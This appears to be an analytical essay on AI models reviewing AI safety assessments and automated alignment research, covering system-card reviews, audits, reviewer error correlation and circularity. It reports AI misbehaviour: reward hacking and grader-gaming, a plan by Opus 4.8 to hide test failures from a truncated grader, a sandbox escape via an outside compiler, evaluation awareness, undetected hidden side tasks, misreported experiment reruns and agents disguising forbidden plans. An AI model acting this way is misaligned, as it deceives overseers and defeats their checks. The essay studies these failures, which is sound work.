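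An outsider could have spotted the mild bullet points by comparing two parts of the card, but would have found it harder to learn that the authors wanted more time. That wish matters to anyone deciding how far to trust the result. In its launch announcement, Anthropic gives the assessment's conclusion as "largely well-aligned and trustworthy, though not fully ideal in its behavior". Someone who also reads the review learns that the authors had open questions when they reached that conclusion.

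The same announcement describes Mythos Preview as the best-aligned model Anthropic had trained, according to Anthropic's evaluations. That is a reason to use it as the reviewer, but the evidence comes from the same kind of assessment it was reviewing. Its record at ordinary work was also mixed. Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, goes through incidents Anthropic had disclosed, in which Mythos Preview repeatedly stated plausible guesses as verified facts, marked material as verified when nobody had verified it, and wrote an elaborate report after a tool returned nothing. Such failures are a problem in a reviewer whose main job is to compare a draft with private messages, because readers can't repeat the comparison.

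### Opus 4.8: a copied review and a missing test

When Anthropic repeated the exercise for Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview came across information about its earlier review of the Opus 4.7 card and produced a very similar review. Anthropic then asked it to avoid discussion of previous reviews, listed places where it might find such "spoilers", and published a review written under those instructions.

The review had barely changed, even though the model under assessment, the draft and the evidence all had. A review can evidently sound well informed without depending much on the document it reviews. AAAI's 2027 pilot takes a precaution with human reviewers similar to Anthropic's note. But the note can't remove every opinion that the model might copy, because Slack also contains the authors' views of their own work, which the model has to read to do the task.

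The second attempt produced a much more specific review. Anthropic's biggest internal concern about Opus 4.8 was that it speculated about graders, the programs or models that score its work during training. In roughly 0.1% of training episodes, it considered how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task's stated purpose. For example, it chose what to submit by guessing what a hidden test would catch. Analysis of the network's internal activity suggested that it sometimes did this without writing it down. Anthropic worried that the model might care more about appearing to succeed than about succeeding. However, it concluded that the model's outward behaviour had not got worse, because Opus 4.8 did better than earlier models in training, tests and simulated work.

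Mythos Preview pointed out that no evaluation specifically tested for training-gaming, which is when a model does what graders reward without adopting the behaviour the training is meant to teach. The objection is a good one, because a model skilled at satisfying graders may also do well on general behavioural tests, which makes good results on those tests weak evidence against training-gaming.

Mythos Preview also made two smaller points. Opus 4.8 sometimes stopped work early and presented this as a matter of principle. Mythos Preview asked for a clearer link between user reports of this behaviour and evidence that Opus 4.8 knew it was taking a shortcut. It also asked the authors to confirm that a claim about behaviour late in training held for the version Anthropic was releasing. It found no false statements and no sign that anything had been left out in bad faith.

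Anthropic called the review "broadly reasonable" and agreed that it would ideally report better measurements of training-gaming. Its reply doesn't mention the two smaller points, though it may have addressed them in the text. The summary of findings still states that the trend "did not translate to more unwanted outward behavior", without the caveat, which appears in the review two pages later. Reviewing a near-final draft can improve the wording, but it leaves little time to design and run a missing test.

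### Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1: omissions and answers

For the September card, Anthropic asked Mythos 5 the same question, again with a warning about spoilers. Mythos 5 reported comparing the draft with training-run readouts, incident reports and the authors' working discussions. It also spot-checked some figures and found that they matched the underlying data. One was a comparison the authors had corrected during drafting, after someone found a bug in an evaluation.

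Its criticisms concerned what the authors had left out, and this time Anthropic answered each of them.

The most serious omission concerned an incident during external testing. A partner ran Fable 5.1 in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, but let it send code to a compiler outside the sandbox. In one of thousands of trials, the model used the compiler to retrieve files it should not have been able to reach. The card describes this incident, but Mythos 5 noted that staff had grouped it with two other observations of similar behaviour, which the card covers only in aggregate. Anthropic replied that it needed third parties' approval to describe those two and considered neither as concerning as the first. That may well be true, but readers cannot check it.

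The partner later found that Fable 5 had used the same exploit. Fable 5 is the public version of the reviewer, Mythos 5, so the reviewer was judging how the card treated the reviewer's own behaviour. In this case it asked for more disclosure, where a lenient reviewer would probably have asked for less.

Mythos 5 also noted that the card left out a borderline result on sensitive content. Anthropic answered that the result was within the range of random noise. This is a fair reason to omit a result, but Anthropic doesn't apply it consistently. The same card reports that Mythos 5.1 had a slightly lower net score than Mythos 5 on factual questions, though that difference is also within the margin of error.

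The remaining criticism was that the card's list of blind spots was incomplete. In Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, one model puts another through simulated situations, and Mythos 5 criticised the audit for having too few scenarios for some rare but serious behaviours. Anthropic replied that the main internal discussion had been about behaviours too rare to measure in any feasible number of sessions, and that all behavioural testing has this limit.

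The reply is right about behaviours that occur rarely and at random. The audit of Opus 4.8 had about 2,600 sessions, which gives only a 23% chance of detecting a behaviour that occurs at random in 1 session out of 10,000. But a behaviour may also be rare because the situation that triggers it is rare. If a model misbehaves half the time in one unusual situation, and no scenario covers that situation, the audit will miss the behaviour however many sessions it includes. Adding one suitable scenario, with two sessions, would give a 75% chance of finding it. Mythos 5's criticism was about scenario coverage, which Anthropic could improve.

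### Accurate records and accurate conclusions

The main limit of these reviews, as Mowshowitz points out, is that Anthropic asked Mythos Preview whether the draft was a broadly accurate summary of the company's internal investigations, not whether those investigations had reached the right answer. He adds that the prompt doesn't feel like full permission for the model to say what it really thinks. Anthropic asked the same question in nearly the same words for the two later cards.

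A faithful report can repeat a mistake in the records. The security company Gray Swan, which attacks Claude models with prompt injections to test how well they resist, found such a mistake in its results for earlier system cards. Some runs labelled "without thinking" had let the model reason before answering, because a default setting had changed. Claude did not review these results, because they fell outside the alignment section. But until Gray Swan noticed the error, a reviewer who compared the cards with the records would presumably have found that they agreed.

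The same limit applies to dangers that nobody inside the company has seen. Anthropic acknowledges that outside evaluators caught recent problems that its own alignment evaluations did not, including the disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests. After those disclosures, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". A model that compared a draft with Slack before anyone knew about the incidents would have found no discussion of them.

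The published reviews sometimes go beyond checking the record. Mythos Preview's remark about training-gaming, for example, concerns the design of the assessment. Readers can't tell whether the model produced this criticism itself or found it in a researcher's message. If it came from a researcher, the remark would not be a new criticism, but it would be useful in a different way, as evidence that the model will pass on criticism from staff.

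Drake Thomas of Anthropic, whom Mowshowitz quotes, defends this kind of review as an underused way to verify claims that rest on information a company can't easily share. Outsiders may doubt Anthropic's judgement of a messy question because the company has reasons to prefer one answer, but they can more easily believe that it didn't blatantly lie about what a model replied to a published prompt.

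This is an advantage, but honestly reporting one reply isn't quite enough. Anthropic ran the Opus 4.8 review at least once before getting the version it printed. It had a good reason and disclosed it, but the quoted prompts and replies don't show how many attempts it made in total. If each run has a 20% chance of producing a glowing review, a developer that runs the review five times has a 67% chance of getting at least one. Thomas's argument would be stronger if Anthropic committed to a fixed number of runs and published them all.

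It also depends on whether the reviewer would object to a bad summary. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris suggested testing this by making the summary unreasonable to various degrees and seeing whether the verdict changed. The sections on Opus 4.8 and on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 report no such test.

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 drafts are fair, the other 100 are misleading, and the reviewer approves 95% of the fair ones. If it also approves 80 of the misleading drafts, then 855 of its 935 approvals are correct, or 91%, which is barely more than the 90% readers would have assumed without any review. If it approves only 10 of the misleading drafts, 99% of its approvals are correct. Mythos gave favourable verdicts on all three of the real drafts, but three verdicts are too few to tell which of these reviewers it resembles.

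Mowshowitz would also let selected outsiders talk at length with a model that has internal access, while Anthropic watched for leaks of confidential material. Ideally the model would also investigate on its own. An outsider could then ask which result the staff trusted least, or whether anyone had objected to the release. This would address the narrow question better than running the same prompt again.

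Anthropic has used human reviewers for similar work. Its pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025) includes reviews by its internal Alignment Stress-Testing team and by METR, an independent evaluator. For Opus 4.6, the internal team reviewed and criticised the reports on dangerous capabilities before the chief executive and another senior official decided which safeguards the model needed. A model can read far more messages than these reviewers could, but METR doesn't work for Anthropic or share Claude's training.

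### The models that ran the tests

Claude models do much of the work in an alignment assessment before one of them reviews it. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 already included automated behavioural audits. By Opus 4.8, these audits had become a large operation.

Anthropic started with about 1,300 scenario descriptions, most written by people. The scenarios covered attempts at misuse, high- and low-stakes chances to misbehave, and routine requests. For each one, an investigator model probed Opus 4.8, the target. The investigator could play the user, invent tools and their results, insert text into the target's earlier replies, and rewind the conversation to try something else. Some sessions used real software on isolated computers. A judge model then scored the target's behaviour on several dozen dimensions, such as deception, reckless tool use and cooperation with fraud.

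Two investigators each worked through the list, for a total of 2,600 sessions. One was a version of Opus 4.7 without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, which Anthropic expected to be especially good at eliciting misuse. The other was Mythos Preview. Anthropic reports that the two generally agreed, and that switching between them would never have reversed a significant difference between models. Their agreement shows that the results don't depend on one investigator's behavior. It is weaker evidence that the results are right, because both investigators are Claude models and may overlook the same approaches.

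Mythos Preview therefore helped produce the main behavioural evidence on Opus 4.8 and later reviewed the report that relied on it. Its published review doesn't mention this. A conference would normally treat that as a conflict of interest for a human reviewer. If Mythos Preview failed to test for some weakness as an investigator, it might also be less likely to notice the gap as a reviewer.

Models also select much of what people read. Anthropic looked for problems during the training of Opus 4.8 by sampling several hundred thousand transcripts. Tools based on Opus 4.7 summarised them in stages and rated each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour, and researchers read summaries and related transcripts. They found the speculation about graders this way, so the method works to some extent. But a detail that the first summary leaves out can't affect the rating, however serious it is.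 For Mythos 5.1, experts read hundreds of transcripts themselves, while targeted tests alone generated tens of thousands.

Opus 4.8 itself planned a way around a similar check. A grader model was supposed to stop it from finishing a programming task too early, but the grader received only the last 400 kilobytes of the transcript. Opus 4.8 read the grader's script, concluded that the grader was wrong about some failing tests, and planned to avoid the word "failed" and print enough successful output to push the earlier failures out of the grader's view. Anthropic's automated monitoring caught this and rated such attempts as very rare. The grader was part of a work tool, not the alignment assessment, but a screening model that receives only part of a transcript could fail in the same way.

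Some Claude graders are also slightly lenient towards transcripts labelled as Claude's. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic's test for this still works, because Claude may recognise text from a small Claude model however it is labelled. Mowshowitz would instead use real transcripts from Claude and from other companies' models, and compare Claude's scores with those of a different judge.

The assessment also depends on the code that runs the tests. The card for Opus 4.6 has a section on "evaluation integrity under time pressure", and Anthropic's staff used the model to help debug the code for its own evaluations. A mistake or a deliberate change by the model could alter a result before anyone recorded it. A later reviewer would find that the report matched the recorded result and approve it. Human programmers also introduce bugs, but the code does not measure their behaviour.

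Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 treats the model's inability to undermine its alignment assessment as a claim that needs its own support. One reason it gives is the model's limited reliability on complex tasks. That was reasonable for a model of early 2026, but it becomes less convincing as models become more capable.

*Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* credits Anthropic for printing the model's reservations in full, but argues that Anthropic increasingly treats signals that once called for independent judgement as a routine part of its release process, instead of pausing to recalibrate its tests. Anthropic still involves outside testers, so the process isn't entirely internal. The criticism applies best to stages where one Claude model produces the evidence, another selects what people see, and a third confirms that the report describes the evidence correctly.

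### Tests that the model recognises

Anthropic is fairly open about other weaknesses in its assessments. In the September card, it says the audit's coverage was relatively thin for situations with several AI agents and for very long tasks. It also reports that Mythos 5.1 can control its written reasoning and complete hidden side tasks without detection, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

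Evaluation awareness is a more general problem because it can affect every behavioural test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a critique of the next card, for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, focuses on the share of audit transcripts that showed it. A model with tools for reading the audited model's internal activity examined each transcript, and a judge model scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher meant that the audited model internally treated the situation as a test and that this was connected to a concrete choice it made. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts reached that level, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

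cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, either in direction or in size. Without one, readers can't correct the audit's results. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 3% of situations it believes are real but in only 1% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 43% of the audit as a test, it will misbehave in about 2.1% of sessions, so the audit will understate its real rate by almost a third. If awareness merely changed the model's tone, the audit would need no correction.

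Anthropic had measured this more directly for earlier models by suppressing their internal sense of being tested. The effects were modest for Opus 4.7 and moderate for Opus 4.8. A model that compares a draft report with internal discussions could notice that such a measurement was missing if staff had made or discussed one. Otherwise, the model would have to go beyond the question in Anthropic's prompt to request one.

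## Can models judge safety research that models have carried out?

Models now carry out some safety research, and they produce it much faster than people can check it. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, describes AI agents that proposed 1,601 ways of training models to behave better. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours, at about $4 an hour each. The agents cost at most $960 per problem, or roughly $6 per proposed method, not counting the computers used for training.

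The study paid its human researchers $150 an hour. At four hours per method, each check would cost $600, and checking all 1,601 methods would take one researcher more than three years of full-time work. Programs and other models therefore did most of the checking.

### Ten alignment failures and one score

The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce ten failures in small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters:

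- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
- complying with jailbreaks
- following injected instructions
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking, or exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants
- concealing uncertainty

An agent could change how the model was trained and on what data, and could adjust the model's internal activity directly. It could not use test questions, copy answers from a stronger model, or train for more than about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. Before training, the agent wrote a short paper describing its method, without results. Other instances of Opus 4.8 then checked whether the code obeyed the rules and matched the paper.

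Each failure had three to five public tests. The score for a test was the share of the gap to perfect performance that the new training closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

Raising a score from 0.60 to 0.70, for example, closes 25% of the gap. The study combined the test results using a geometric mean, which gives a lower total when progress is uneven. An agent that closed 50%, 50% and 2% of the gaps on three tests would get a total of 17%, although the ordinary average is 34%. If any test showed no improvement, the total was zero.

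The agents raised this score for all ten failures, but their best method for sycophancy closed only 26.4% of the gap.

### Who or what judged each result

| Check | Result | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Tests the agents worked on | Scores rose for all ten failures | A program for some tests, a model for others |
| General knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following | No statistically clear loss with the reported methods | A program |
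| Held-out test that the agents never saw | Top method beat the original model for all ten failures | A program or a model, depending on the test |
| Multi-turn audit | Safer for almost every failure and conversation length | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Larger models, 1.8 to 4.7 times the size (4.5 for deception) | Gains persisted | The same judges as for the held-out test and the audit |
| Search for cheating | 39 of 1,601 methods flagged | Claude Opus 4.8 |

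People chose the failures and the tests. Before accepting a test, they read about 25 of its questions and 25 model responses.

The held-out test matters because an agent can raise a score without fixing the underlying problem. When Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave one team a single test of prompt injection, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. On two other tests of the same failure, the method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other, widening the gap by 11.9%.

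The audit relied most heavily on a model's judgement. It worked much like the automated audit in Anthropic's system cards. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both ran the conversations and scored the worst behaviour in each from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. On deception, the original model scored 7.5 and the agents' winning method 5.7. A method from the middle of the agents' ranking scored 5.4, which is not distinguishable from the winner's score. The later improvements on the public tests may therefore have added little safety, although the researchers made this comparison for only two failures.

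A scoring program can correctly measure how much ability a model loses, but it can't judge whether the loss is acceptable in exchange for less deception. Instruction-following got worse with the reported method for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. These methods passed because the check generally rejected only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The researchers acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse in ability but doesn't show that ability is unchanged.

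The search for cheating has a different weakness. Opus 4.8 both ran the agents and confirmed the cases, so the 39 include only cheating that it could recognise. Most of the flagged agents had rerun the same method in the hope of a lucky score. Others copied a test's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan so that the model checking it would approve.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8 for about 60 hours. The trained model scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. That is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but the agents were trying to improve the audit score itself, so the audit was no longer the independent check it had been for the small models.

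### The comparison with experienced researchers

The study also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each had up to eight hours to describe a training method for one of seven failures. The study's team implemented the ideas and scored them with the same tests it used for the agents' methods.

The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. For three of the failures, no human idea both raised the score and passed the check on general ability. On the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours on average to beat the best human idea.

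This doesn't show that the agents are better researchers. They could test a method, see its score and try again, while the people had to submit an idea without testing it. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods per failure, and the best of many noisy measurements is usually too high. If 150 equally good methods had random errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest-scoring one would appear about 5 points better than it was. Chen, Wen and Kirchner make both points and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

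In a fairer test, some agents started from a human idea and others chose their own. The 30 runs with human ideas did no better than the 30 without. Human suggestions apparently added little when the goal was to raise a fixed score, though people had chosen that score.

### Research without a fixed score

Agents did much worse when they had to decide what would count as a good answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. One was about how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was about how to detect when the input to a model for tabular data no longer resembles the data it was built to handle. Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing time for experiments.

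Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results. They gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, and their first hypotheses resembled those in the original papers. But the agents tested those ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, abandoned them quickly and wrote up the failures as findings. In the second paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none helped and concluded that no such signal would, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

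The reviewers had spent months on their own answers and knew that an AI had written the papers, so they may have been harsher than outside reviewers would be. But bias can't explain everything, because both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, which alone would have led to desk rejection.

Agents can also mislead readers when there is a clear score. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents tried to invent a training technique as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to achieve 35% of the human method's gain, but this fell to 15% after correcting for slower training and removing gains that didn't come from its technique. Claude Fable 5's technique produced no real improvement.

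Both agents had rerun nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both write-ups also presented borrowed ideas as largely new. People found these problems by checking every result. A model that reviewed only Sol's write-up could not have counted the unreported reruns, just as the reviewing systems in Litvak's test failed to notice that statements were missing from a paper. With the experiment logs, a program or a model could count the reruns fairly easily.

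### How model reviewers rated the agents' papers

Kirgis and colleagues had the agents send their drafts to model reviewers. A separate instance that saw only the finished PDF never recommended acceptance, but its usual verdict of "Weak Reject" was much milder than the human experts' judgments. It raised many of the experts' objections, including the one about hand-picked data, but listed the fatal problems alongside minor ones. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

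One outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave the recommendation too much weight and cited it in their final reports, despite less favourable reviews from other tools.

These results can't show whether the stricter model reviewer recognises good research. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have reached the same verdicts.

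A larger study included human-written papers for comparison. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, had three agents write 117 computer science papers. The Stanford tool reviewed only the manuscripts, then the three agents reviewed every paper with access to its code and logs. The researchers themselves checked whether the papers matched the experiments.

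| Writing agent | Stanford tool's average score | Change when reviewers saw code and logs | Papers that misreported results or methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.45 | −0.85 | 31% |
| Codex | 4.93 | −0.42 | 5% |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | −0.86 | 77% |

Judged on the manuscripts alone, Claude Code's papers looked about as good as human submissions to ICLR 2025. The tool gave the rejected submissions an average score of 5.34 and the accepted ones 5.59. Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading venue.

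Access to the files probably helped, but the drop in scores doesn't reliably show how much, because the reviewers changed along with the evidence. Even Codex's papers lost 0.42 points, although few of them contained misreported work. Kimi Code misreported its work more than twice as often as Claude Code, but its papers lost almost the same amount. A list of the specific claims that don't match the files is therefore more useful than a low score from a model with access to them.

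Good agreement with past conference decisions wouldn't show that a model can judge safety research done by models either. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, a 2026 paper, describes a reviewer that combines five reviews by OpenAI's o4-mini. Its balanced accuracy on ICLR decisions was 69%, compared with 66% for people. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that a reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. By the same measure, the Stanford tool would get 62%, since it favoured 76% of the accepted papers and 52% of the rejected ones in the sample used by Zhang and colleagues. But people wrote nearly all the papers behind these figures, and presumably ran the experiments they reported, so a reviewer can do well on them without being able to detect invented results.

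### Which safety claims can a reviewer check?

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish "crisp" research tasks from "fuzzy" ones. A crisp task has a result that someone can verify, such as a proof or a working program. A fuzzy task has no clear standard of success, so reasonable experts may disagree about the answer. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, because neither training on human feedback nor human review will correct the errors.

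Safety research contains many such tasks because researchers can't safely give a powerful model the chance to cause a disaster and see what it does. They measure something else, such as honesty in a test, and then judge what it implies. Most safety papers therefore combine claims that a reviewer can check with claims that need judgement:

| Type of paper | What a reviewer can check | What needs judgement |
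|---|---|---|
| Training against a failure such as sycophancy | Whether test scores rise and the code matches the description | Whether the tests capture the failure, and which side effects matter |
| Red-teaming | Whether an attack produces the harmful output | Whether unsuccessful attacks show that the model is safe |
| Interpretability | Whether a signal predicts lies in labelled examples | Whether it detects deception or only something that accompanies it |
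| Scalable oversight | Whether supervisors reach correct answers to questions with known answers | Whether the method works where nobody knows the answer |
| Safety case | Whether the cited results are accurate | Whether they are sufficient for the proposed use |

The study of alignment failures falls mostly in the middle column, which is why automated checking worked fairly well there. People still had to anticipate how a model could score better but be worse. When agents worked on ten failures at once in a larger model, their highest-scoring attempt scored more than twice as high as the best attempt that passed every check. It would have ranked first without a check for refusals of harmless requests, which it failed because its model refused too many.

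Papers that report a vulnerability are generally easier to verify than papers that claim safety. A reviewer can rerun one successful attack and see the harmful answer. But a hundred failed attacks show safety only if the search was broad enough. Concluding too much from them repeats the mistake of the agent that tried a few internal signals and ruled out the rest.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that training could make the remaining errors harder to find. Suppose that an agent's research contains 100 errors, of which human reviewers would notice 80. Training on the reviewers' approval might remove 76 of those 80 and none of the 20 they overlook. The research would then contain only 24 errors, but reviewers would notice just 4 of them. The share they catch would fall from 80% to 17%, and the research would look almost flawless to them. A model reviewer would help if it detected some of the other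 20, but it can't learn to do so from the same reviewers' approval.

Errors can also arise even when every paper is correct. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerously misaligned, and that it passes three safety tests. Each test passes every safe model but also 20% of misaligned ones. If the tests fail independently, the chance that the model is misaligned falls to about 0.09%. If they all miss the same models, it falls only to about 2.2%. A reviewer who confirmed all three results could still approve a safety report that was far too confident because it wrongly treated the tests as independent.

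## Is a model's verdict on its own safety research circular?

Suppose a developer publishes evidence that its new model is honest, and the same model reviews that evidence and approves it. A sceptic could object:

1. The approval supports the claim only if the reviewer honestly reports what it finds.
2. The only reason to believe that it does is the evidence it has just reviewed.
3. The approval therefore counts only for people who already accept the claim.

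The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model deceives people, and an honest model would approve this report 95% of the time. If a deceptive model would also approve it 95% of the time, approval leaves the chance of deception at 10%. If a deceptive model would approve it only half the time, perhaps because it lies about some subjects and not others, approval lowers the chance to about 5.5%. Approval is evidence of honesty only to the extent that an honest model is more likely to give it than a deceptive one.

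### When the objection holds strictly

The second premise is often false. A paper might show that a model resists jailbreaks, and the same model might check the paper's statistics. Readers have to trust the model's competence and honesty, which the paper doesn't test. They may have other grounds for trusting both, such as the model's record of finding planted errors. Those grounds aren't fully independent of the paper's subject, because a fault in training could damage both honesty and jailbreak resistance.

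Readers don't need to trust a model's motives when they can check its claims, for example when it points out that the percentages in a table add up to 130 or supplies a proof that a program can verify.

Mythos Preview's review of the Opus 4.7 assessment wasn't strictly circular, because it was about a different model. It was still less independent than an outsider's review, and Anthropic's reasons for trusting Mythos Preview came from the same kind of assessment. If each Claude model vouches for the next, a flaw that one model can't detect may pass to all the later ones unless someone outside the Claude family checks.

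A review that isn't circular can still be wrong. A reviewer from the same model family may miss the same errors the authors missed, be too lenient toward a related model, lie, or say what the developer seems to want to hear. These four problems differ a lot in the evidence for them and in how much it helps to use another developer's model.

### Shared blind spots

A reviewer is unlikely to notice a mistake in someone else's work if it would have made the same mistake itself. This can happen without bad intent, and researchers have measured it more thoroughly than the other three problems.

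Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of serious flaws. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. In general, if each misses a share *p* and their misses have a correlation of *r*, the share that both miss is

p² + r × p(1 − p)

If two reviewers each miss 20% of serious flaws and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both miss a given flaw is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%. Out of 1,000 serious flaws, the first reviewer misses 200. An independent second reviewer would catch 160 of those, but the correlated one catches only 80. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) points out that a perfectly correlated second reviewer adds nothing.

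Correlations near 0.5 are realistic for current models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas less than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

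In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested newer models on choosing the better of two answers. The errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, each from a different developer, had a correlation of 0.56 on a general set of answers and 0.60 on a safety-related set.

Two further studies compared models within and across families. *SynthAVE* (2026) used models to check product labels for online shops. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) used probes, which read a model's internal activity, to see which claims the model treats as true.

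| Study | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Hossain and colleagues, leading models | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* | 0.36 | 0.26 |

If each reviewer misses 20% of flaws, even the largest gap in the table would reduce the share that both miss from 12.5% to 9.4%, still more than double the 4% for independent reviewers. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* also concludes that mixing model families lowers the correlation between their errors but doesn't remove their shared blind spot. In the worst cases, both models accept a false claim and reject the corresponding true one. Their answers are then consistent, so checking for contradictions won't reveal the error.

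Part of the correlation arises because some flaws are hard for all models to spot, whether or not they are related to the author. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test on difficult mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at recognising errors in its own solutions than in those of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4, but GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions. Kinship also seems to contribute. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had models check answers to questions about medical images without telling them which model had answered. Every model accepted its own errors more readily than other models' errors, even after the researchers accounted for how convincing each model's errors were in general.

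The problem may grow as models improve. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

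Using a much weaker model as the second reviewer lowers the correlation between the reviewers' errors, but it would add little protection and many false alarms. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones, but the small models were wrong about a third of the time and the leading ones about a ninth. At those rates, a leading model and a small one would both be wrong on about 4.8% of items, compared with about 5.3% for two leading models from different developers.

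Zubeldia and colleagues tested something closer to reviewing research. They compared which planted errors six reviewing systems found in the astrophysics papers, and the correlations between pairs of systems ranged from 0.2 to 0.54. These figures don't isolate the effect of the developer, because some of the systems combined models from three companies. The correlation between Skepthical and Claude Code, two of the best systems, was 0.27 overall and close to zero for errors in citations and numbers. Skepthical had to read the cited papers and Claude Code could write its own programs to check for errors, so differences in method may matter as much as differences in developer.

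Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude had written. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by another developer's model together found 56.7%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from adding a stronger reviewer rather than simply a different one. Song also had no raw output for the same-model reviews, which makes that half of the comparison less reliable.

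Different models also tend to make similar criticisms. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), researchers asked models and experts to name the limitations of cancer studies. The models tended to name similar limitations, while the experts named different and complementary ones.

None of these studies used AI safety papers, so 0.5 is only a plausible guess for reviewers of safety research. Another developer's model would probably help somewhat, but its name is a poor guide to how much. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) instead measured how differently 38 models respond to ordinary chat prompts. Groups of five chosen for these differences still gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups.

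### Leniency towards relatives

A model reviewing a related model's safety results may notice a flaw and excuse it. Tests of self-preference provide some evidence of this leniency, but it varies between models and is often small. Mythos 5.1 gave scores about 0.1 points higher, out of ten, when told that Claude was the author.

Some apparent leniency comes from models making the same errors. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, the marking overrated weaker models, especially those from the same company as the marking model. Favouritism could not have caused this, because the marking model had only answered the same questions. If both models gave the same wrong answer, it counted as right.

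A model might be more lenient when its verdict could affect a related model's release, but this remains conjecture. The published Claude reviews offer slight evidence against it, since they include a request by Mythos 5 for Anthropic to disclose more about an incident that reflected badly on Mythos 5 itself. Using another developer's model as the reviewer should remove most favouritism towards related models. That reviewer might be too harsh on a competitor's model, but in a safety report, excessive harshness is usually less dangerous than leniency.

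### A deliberately false verdict

A model might recognise a serious flaw and approve the report anyway, for instance to get its successor released or to keep a goal hidden. The circularity objection is strongest in this case, because a model that is better at deception will write more reassuring reviews. A good record on ordinary papers is weak evidence against such deception, since a strategic model would deceive only on reports that affect its goals.

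Models have shown some of the necessary abilities. Opus 4.8 planned to hide test failures from a grader, and Mythos 5.1 can complete hidden side tasks without detection. Agents can also misbehave in large groups. Tieman and Markou cite the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which hundreds of agents coordinated on harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few of them refused.

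These cases don't show a model knowingly approving a flawed safety report. Whether current models would do so is conjecture, and reading their reviews can't settle the question, because a successful lie would look like an honest mistake or a fair verdict.

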